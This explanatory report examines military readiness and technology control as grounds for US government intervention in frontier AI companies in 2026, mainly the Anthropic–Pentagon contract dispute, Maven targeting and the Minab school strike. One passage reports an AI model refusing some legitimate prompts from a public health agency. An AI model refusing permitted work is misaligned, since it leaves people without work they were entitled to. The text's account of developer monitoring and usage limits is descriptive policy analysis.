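# Military readiness and control of sensitive technology as grounds for government intervention in AI companies

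## What governments want from AI companies and how they can intervene

Governments give two national security reasons for intervening in the companies that build the most capable AI models. One is military readiness, the ability of armed forces to carry out their missions. The other is control of sensitive technology, meaning technology that could do grave harm in the hands of an adversary or a criminal. The first is an argument for giving the state more access to the models, and the second is an argument for giving everyone else less. Most of the measures that officials have taken or threatened on these grounds come from the United States in 2026, and several arose from a dispute over contract terms between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

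A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Ability is hard to define in law, so California's legislators used computing power instead. Their act of September 2025, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking and other cyber abilities. A model trained with less computing power than California's threshold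 but very good at breaking into computers could therefore fall under the federal order and outside the California act.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, even if the developer objects. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, and that no change in a vendor's policy or finances can take that ability away. The argument concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but a government can physically run a copy that a developer hands over under contract in the same way.

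That seems right for a model the government already has, but much less so for the next one. In the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A copy of last year's weights doesn't meet that goal, so a military that wants to stay current needs the developer to keep delivering new models.

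### How a model reaches a military user

A military can get access to a model through a contractor's software, through a cloud provider, or as a version that the developer makes for classified networks. In practice these routes overlap. In 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a defense contractor that builds data-analysis systems, announced that Anthropic's model, Claude, would run inside Palantir's software on Amazon's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) then introduced a special version that refuses less often when a user gives it classified material and is better at handling the languages and documents that intelligence agencies work with. Anthropic later said that Claude Gov ran on Amazon's infrastructure and that Claude was also built into Palantir's workflows on classified networks.

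An analyst may use one company's software, on a second company's machines, to query a third company's model. The contractor, rather than the Pentagon, may therefore be the party that accepted the model developer's terms of use.

Suppliers and methods also vary with the secrecy of the work. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 includes sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). For unclassified work, the Pentagon opened the website GenAI.mil to its whole workforce in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the site now also offers military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. For the classified levels, the War Department announced agreements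 with eight companies in spring 2026: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though some of them matter here mainly for their chips or cloud services. One stated purpose of the agreements was to avoid dependence on a single vendor.

Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users in the first five months, and by September 2026 the site had more than 2 million in a single week, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. But user counts don't fully show what people can do with the tool. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil,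 this official could not build agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) or connect the model to an inbox. This is one anonymous user's account, and the Pentagon said in its own release that the platform has hundreds of thousands of agents. Still, an entire military can have access to a model without being able to use much of its ability, and in this official's case the limits came from the government's systems rather than a developer's terms.

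### Where limits on use sit

A developer can try to prevent some uses of its model through the model's training, monitoring software around the model, or the contract. The statement of facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes all three for Claude, and is the fullest public account of how this works for a military customer.

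In training, the developer shapes the model to follow human intentions more reliably and to refuse certain requests. Engineers call this alignment, and its results are part of the model's weights. Separate monitoring software reads the model's inputs and outputs and can flag or block an exchange in real time. The contract contains the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Technical limits can block legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then had to resolve the problem. Contract terms don't block prompts, but they also don't stop a customer who is willing to break them.

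What the developer can change after delivery depends mostly on who runs the machines. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, once Anthropic hands over Claude Gov, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. To change the model's behavior, it must train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. Monitoring software on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic is left with only the contract, which it has no technical means of enforcing.

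OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. It runs the monitoring software itself and can update it after delivery. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work alongside the military users. By this account, the developer keeps some control over the model for as long as the service runs. Google's arrangement seems to fall somewhere in between. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A developer's software can therefore enforce limits that the customer sets.

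Neither party can rewrite a contract alone, but a developer can usually end one if the customer breaks it, and OpenAI says it could do so. That right is of little use if the developer cannot detect the breach, which is the weakness of relying on even a strict usage policy after handing over the model. A developer that worries about misuse will therefore want to keep the weights on servers it can supervise. But a supplier that can update its monitoring software at any time can also block something a commander is relying on, by mistake or on purpose, so a military that worries about this will want the weights on its own machines.

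### The forms of intervention

Governments can intervene in several ways. From mildest to strongest, they are roughly these:

1. Purchase terms: the government, as a customer, writes what it wants into the contract, as Hegseth did when he ordered an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, into every contract for AI services.
2. Exclusion from government work: officials bar a company's products from government systems, for example through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that the product endangers those systems.
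3. Compelled supply: the government orders a company to provide its model, for which the likeliest American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.
4. Restriction of access or release: the government decides who may not have the model, for example through export controls, the rules on sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it, which in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported.
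5. Review before release: officials examine a model before customers get it, as under the June 2026 order, which invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
6. Ownership: the state takes over the company or its essential assets, which is nationalization.

The ranking is based on how much of the company's own judgment the state replaces, and it assumes that each measure is binding, which is often in doubt. The June 2026 order describes its review as voluntary and disclaims any licensing or permit requirement, so on paper it is milder than an order to supply. Exclusion can hurt a company far more than its second place in the ranking suggests if many of the company's private customers are defense contractors. It is also an odd way to improve military readiness, because it leaves the state with one fewer supplier. It makes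 sense if the product really is dangerous, and it can also serve as a threat to get better purchase terms.

Of these measures, only nationalization makes the state the owner of the company. The others are forms of state control, the power to decide how a company's model is built, supplied, released or used, and they do not change who owns the shares. Governments have so far asked for fairly specific things, such as getting the newest model on a classified network or keeping a dangerous one from foreign users. A government can get these without owning the company and taking on its payroll, its debts and the job of training the next model. Owning shares also does not guarantee control, since a state with a small stake may have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

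Regulation for public safety overlaps with intervention for national security but differs in whom it covers and how much it makes public. Under the California act, for example, large frontier developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These duties apply to every company above the threshold, and much of the result is public. Intervention for national security often targets one company, and it relies on evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as the classified tests in the June 2026 order.

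Safety regulation and intervention for national security may address the same dangers. California, for example, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, which intelligence officials would want too. But intervention for military readiness can push companies in the opposite direction from safety regulation. In his memorandum, Hegseth rejects usage policies that limit lawful military applications and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", a ranking that a safety regulator would be unlikely to accept.

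### Legal terms

A statute is a law that Congress has passed. It gives an agency a power and usually sets conditions on it, such as whom officials must consult and what they must put in writing before acting. If officials don't meet a condition, a court can set their decision aside even when the goal was legitimate.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds private companies only as far as the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The June 2026 order ends with the usual provisions that agencies must carry it out consistently with existing law and within the money Congress has provided, and that nobody can sue the government based on the order alone.

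A company that thinks an agency has broken the law normally sues in a federal district court, where a single judge hears the case. The judge may issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A preliminary injunction is meant to prevent harm while the case continues and is not a final ruling on who is right. The losing side can go to a court of appeals, where a panel of usually three judges reviews the decision. For some statutes, Congress has sent challenges directly to an appeals court, so two courts can review closely related government actions at the same time and reach different results.

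Deference is a court's practice of giving weight to the executive's judgment on matters the executive knows better. It is strongest in national security, where judges don't have the intelligence reports and aren't responsible if things go wrong. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California acknowledged that it owed the government deference on weighty national security questions, but ruled against the government on most of the claims because the record contained so little to defer to.

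## The argument from military readiness

Military readiness is the ability of armed forces to act when ordered. An air force, for example, is ready if it has enough working aircraft, trained crews and fuel. Governments also justify AI policy on grounds of superiority, deterrence and industrial capacity, which can call for quite different policies.

Superiority is measured against rivals, and a military can be stronger than all of them and still be unready because half its planes are under repair. Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, so an AI model that nobody outside the Pentagon knows about may make the force readier without deterring anyone. Industrial capacity is the ability to keep replacing what a war uses up. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, raised this concern in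 September 2026 when he asked whether American supply chains could support heavy bombing for months or years.

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns superiority. When critics called for slower AI development, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against giving up safety rules to win such a race. He says the lead doesn't last, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If he is right, the case for racing is weaker, but the argument from readiness still holds. A headquarters whose software stops working during an attack is in trouble however good the enemy's software is. Someone who wants superiority will also tend to leave the companies alone so that they move faster, while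 someone worried about readiness may want to intervene to secure what a company has already built.

### The premises

Officials have made the readiness argument in social media posts and court filings, usually a sentence or two at a time. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces depend on frontier models to carry out their missions, or soon will.
2. Few private companies make these models, and each company can withhold, restrict or alter what it supplies.
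3. A state cannot safely leave a capability it needs in war to someone else's discretion.
4. Buying on the market does not remove that discretion.

Therefore the state may take control of how a company supplies its model, whether or not it also takes ownership.

In April 2026, an appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In a post that Fox News reprinted, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness", which is now the argument's best-known slogan. He wrote that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" if the technology is part of its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Hegseth had written in February that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the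 lives of American troops".

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. After a district judge ruled for Anthropic in August, the institute's lawyer set out the case in more detail in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In the institute's view, a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

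Both statements are conditional. Blanche asks for full access if the military builds the model into its systems, and Thayer accepts that a company can refuse to sell. They defend a choice between full access and no contract, which is much less than state control. To justify forcing a company to supply its model, one must also show that the military can't do without that company, which the first two premises are meant to show.

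Both men also argue that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war. This argument is about authority and would hold equally for a model that added nothing to readiness, so evidence about readiness cannot support or refute it.

### How much the armed forces depend on the models

A force depends on a model if losing the model would stop it from carrying out missions or make it much worse at them, so heavy use doesn't prove dependence.

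James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. That total is hard to reconcile with another report a day later, which gave 2 million users in a single week, though officials may have counted different things. But the site is mainly for back-office work. If it went down for a week, many people would write memos more slowly, but it's hard to think of a mission that would fail. Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where an outage could matter more.

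Claude was already on classified networks. US defense and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The best evidence that the Pentagon depends on Claude comes from the attempt to remove it. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon got six months, apparently because it thought it could not drop Claude as quickly as the civilian agencies could. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" but said in the same post that the company would continue to serve the department during that time.

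The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for commanders, is the clearest example of what the Pentagon stood to lose. Maven combines satellite images, intelligence and other data, and speeds up finding and choosing targets. Frontier models run inside it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. Stanley puts the total for the campaign at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

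The military is also growing more dependent on Maven as it retires the alternatives. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, Stanley said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The military can't easily go back to those systems if Maven fails. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, told the department to make Maven a program of record, a permanent program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

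But these figures describe Maven as a whole, and a frontier model is only one part of it. No public data show how many targets the same staff would have found using Maven without Claude or Grok. Some of the targets had been in US databases for years before the war, so the models can't be credited with finding them.

The government has made its strongest claim about a particular model in a lawsuit over air pollution. The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI, the developer of Grok, over gas turbines that power its data center in Southaven, Mississippi. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asked the court to let it intervene and to dismiss the case. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes a declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief stated that the department "currently relies on" Grok's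 government version in Maven for targeting and other purposes. The department's lawyers credited that version with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

This is a very plain admission of dependence, but it is also advocacy by lawyers who needed Grok to sound indispensable. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, said the filing "isn't about national security" and was an attempt to protect a wealthy company from pollution law, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The statement that Grok was in use seems trustworthy, since officials would gain little by inventing it, but the statement about what forces could not have done without it deserves more doubt.

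Hitting targets is also not the same as carrying out a mission. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. If readiness means being able to carry out missions, strikes per day measure only part of it, although a war's strategy can hardly be blamed on a targeting system.

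The first premise is therefore true in a fairly narrow form. The US military now depends on software that contains frontier models to run an air campaign at its current pace. The evidence that it depends on any one company's model is weaker, and most people who use GenAI.mil do not depend on it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, but by July the administration had neither directly accepted the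 blame nor published them. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on November 26, so everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials and outside researchers.

The accounts agree that the strike on the Minab school stemmed from an old record. The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

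News reports differ on why nobody caught the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times, as retold by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the systems weren't connected and nobody saw the note. CNN's sources said officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform itself displayed such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true, since a general alert that a record is old is different from a note that the building is now a school. Better software might have made the note visible, but it would not have stopped people from skipping warnings to save time.

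Bloomberg's sources also cited compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI as causes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry's findings.

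The role of any particular frontier model is even less clear. In March The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both may describe the same process, because a "point of interest" becomes a target once a hurried officer approves it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI had played a part in the strike. It is not publicly known whether a language model ever processed the Minab record, how long a person looked at Maven's recommendation, or whether a slower process would have caught the error. An officer working from the same database without AI could have made the same mistake, though perhaps without a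 thousand other targets to handle that day.

Staffing may also have mattered. According to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026), Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, and Hegseth cut it back sharply soon after he took office. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes could well help, since the playground was visible from space, but they also make targeting depend on AI at one more step.

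### How few suppliers there are, and how quickly one can replace another

Few AI models are available to the military, at least for secret work. According to The Decoder, Stanley's declaration described Grok as one of four models that support "mission-critical operations" on the secret and top-secret networks, although the Pentagon has eight agreements for classified work.

Grogan denies that frontier models are scarce. He argues that open-weight models had matched commercial ones for most tasks by early 2026, and that training had become cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on its R1 model. If Grogan is right, the second premise fails, because the Pentagon could download what it needs. His argument seems too optimistic for the military case. He notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from Chinese institutions, and a department that worries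 about hidden flaws in an American company's model would have more reason to worry about those. Hegseth also demanded the newest models, and models that match commercial ones on most tasks don't meet that demand.

Switching suppliers takes months. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear on GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, for unclassified work, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. A Pentagon memorandum of March 5 allowed 180 days to remove Claude from all systems. According to a later report, the department was poised to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October, about seven months after the memorandum, though the lawsuits may explain some of that time.

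The 13,000 strikes took 38 days, far less than half a year. If a company had withdrawn its model on the first day, a replacement that still needed security approval would have come too late. A second model that officials had already approved could have taken over much sooner. Readiness therefore depends most on how many approved models are running on the network at once, and the Pentagon has considerable influence over that number.

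Officials have described the market to suit each dispute. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". In June, Stanley told the Mississippi court that Grok had features found in no other frontier model. Each may have been right about the company in question. But Hegseth's statement makes it hard to argue that readiness requires control over Anthropic, and Stanley's suggests that the Pentagon has let itself become dependent on xAI.

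The power to "withhold, restrict or alter" covers different kinds of control, which a comparison with a missile helps to distinguish. A missile in a depot belongs to the military that bought it. The manufacturer can't switch it off, and normally has no say in where it lands. A copy of Claude Gov on government systems is similar in that its developer can't switch it off, and it doesn't degrade. The military can also use it as often as it likes, whereas a missile has to be replaced once it is fired.

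An AI model differs from a weapon because its usage policy still applies after delivery. It also goes out of date much faster than most weapons. Engineers can take a missile apart to see how it works, but nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. The Pentagon instead tests Claude with prompts that imitate real work and compares the answers with earlier results and with what people would have written.

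After delivering a model, the company can withhold the successor and restrict use by contract, but it can't alter the delivered model. OpenAI's cloud service for the Pentagon is much more exposed to such changes, since its safeguards can change during use. Thayer's point that a vendor can be a risk without meaning any harm therefore applies well to the cloud service but rather poorly to Claude Gov, the product the government was actually trying to exclude.

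### Leaving a capability to someone else's discretion

The third premise is too strong as a general rule. Armed forces already leave much to the discretion of others. Allies decide whether the US Air Force may fly from bases on their soil, and civilian contractors repair its aircraft. Commanders accept this because they usually know the limits in advance and can plan around them.

A refusal in the middle of an operation is more dangerous than a restriction known in advance, because it leaves no time to find another tool. If a rule says a model may not steer weapons without human involvement, a commander who wants to do that knows months ahead and can get a different tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner". Pentagon officials dispute this. The disagreement matters a lot because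 the readiness argument is convincing for limits that appear without warning, but much less so for limits that both sides wrote down beforehand.

The premise also has no obvious limit. If a state can't leave a needed capability to others, it presumably can't leave the electricity for that capability to them either, which is roughly what the Justice Department argued about the turbines in Southaven. Officials could use the same reasoning to claim control over Palantir's software, Amazon's servers and the chip factories. A sensible version would depend on how much harm the loss would do, how soon, and whether anything could replace what was lost, and it would cover far fewer companies.

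The state can sometimes also remove this discretion by owning something other than the company. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund a program called "AI Arsenal", which would build data centers that the government owns and contractors operate. According to Mazol, the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. Government data centers would remove the cloud providers' discretion but not the developer's, and would interfere with private enterprise much less than seizing an AI company.

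### Who judges whether a model is reliable

An unreliable model can lower readiness. If a model picks the wrong building, or gathers data its user never asked for, a developer that refuses to allow the use may be helping the military. Amodei made this argument to the Pentagon, writing that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could reliably do and that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He added that the company did not intend to second-guess how the military runs its operations.

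People who have worked on targeting have a similar worry, though it is less about the model itself than about how fast people use it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up such errors. Feldstein pointed out that officers have very little time to review the system's output, and that a design flaw in such a system can do outsized damage. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) is milder, concluding that AI did speed up operations but that analysts still have to know when to question a recommendation. Minab fits all of these warnings, although the false assumption there was years older than the AI.

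The government replies, with some justification, that the military is the better judge of reliability. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests that each version of Claude must pass before operational use, and it doesn't see the military's prompts, so it doesn't know how well the model does in the field. A model that makes mistakes may still be more reliable than an exhausted staff officer with a thousand files to read, and only someone who has seen both at work can compare them. If the model fails, soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences, and the officers in charge are supposed to answer for it.

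But a developer knows things that a customer's tests may miss, such as how the model behaved in training and which odd requests make it fail. It would make sense for the military to decide after reviewing the developer's evidence. A contract that lets the military do anything lawful still allows this, but it leaves the developer no way to insist on it.

The reply also depends on the military checking its own results. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. Central Command changed its procedures after the Minab strike, which suggests that someone learned from it. But the Pentagon had shrunk the office responsible for such checks, and nine months after the strike it still hadn't published its findings. The military would have a stronger claim to deference on reliability if outsiders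 could see how it judged its worst known failure.

Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't defeat the whole readiness argument. It gives a reason to keep a model away from particular tasks until it gets better at them, but the military may still badly need the model for everything else.

### Buying as the alternative

The fourth premise is that the most ordinary solution, paying for what the military needs, isn't enough. A company can turn down the money, as Anthropic did when it gave up Pentagon business over two restrictions. Having several suppliers doesn't help if they all adopt the same restriction. And a contract for today's model doesn't oblige anyone to build or sell the next one. If money and the threat of switching suppliers can solve these problems, the state doesn't need to take control, even if the other three premises are true.

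## Who decides how a military may use a company's model

Anthropic could have kept its Pentagon business by dropping two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. Hegseth wrote that the company, by insisting on them, was trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If he was right, the readiness argument is much stronger.

A supplier has a veto over an operation if the commander needs its consent for that mission. A standing limit rules out a kind of use for every mission, and the commander can read it in the contract beforehand. A supplier can also warn that its product is unfit for some task but leave the customer free to try it at its own risk.

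One clause can combine a standing limit, a judgment about reliability and a veto over operations. A ban on using a model in fully autonomous weapons is a standing limit, but the company may have imposed it because the model isn't reliable enough. If the company grants exceptions case by case, a standing limit also becomes a veto over operations, because a commander who needs an exception has to ask for it. A company that grants exceptions can therefore have more say over operations than one that never does.

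### The negotiations up to February 27, 2026

The fullest account of the talks is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge drew on emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. She also relied on Anthropic head of policy Sarah Heck's description of the last meeting, which the government did not dispute.

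Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger before the dispute. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

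The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. From early December, Amodei and Michael traded arguments and draft contract language by email.

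On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The same passage bans models whose makers have tuned them ideologically in ways that make their answers less truthful. The two requirements are separate, since a truthful model can still come with a contract that forbids some uses. Defense One (2026) explained that under the new term, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, rather than a special, higher one.

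In the emails, Amodei defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude was unreliable. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI enabled things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Michael found the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

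Both sides also argued in public. Amodei called in a January essay for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". By mid-February, officials were threatening to cut Anthropic off. One conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other developers were "just behind" in specialized government work, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported. On the evening of February 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal drafting, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

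On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or the department's affiliates. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

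Overnight into February 26, the Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language that officials called their final offer. Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on the two limits, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). That day, Amodei publicly refused the offer in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats the company as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to security. The beliefs behind the threats are compatible, because one can depend on a supplier one distrusts, but the Pentagon could hardly ban Claude and also compel Anthropic to supply it.

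Amodei did not permanently rule out fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" once models are reliable enough. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them reliable enough, but the Pentagon had not accepted. KVIA reported that Michael responded on X by calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" who wanted to personally control the US military.

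On February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation a little over an hour later. The district court struck down the designation in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under another statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

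### Whether Anthropic wanted a veto

In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Explaining this phrase later to the district court, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits.

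Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, described what seems to be the same conversation. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, also reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts".

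Neither side is neutral. Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival, according to The Next Web. Still, an executive could plausibly say "call us" when asked without warning about an emergency the contract doesn't mention. Having to call a company while missiles are in the air would give it a veto over the operation, which would be a terrible arrangement. A written exemption for missile defense would remove the need for the call, and Amodei repeated on February 24 that Claude could automate missile defense.

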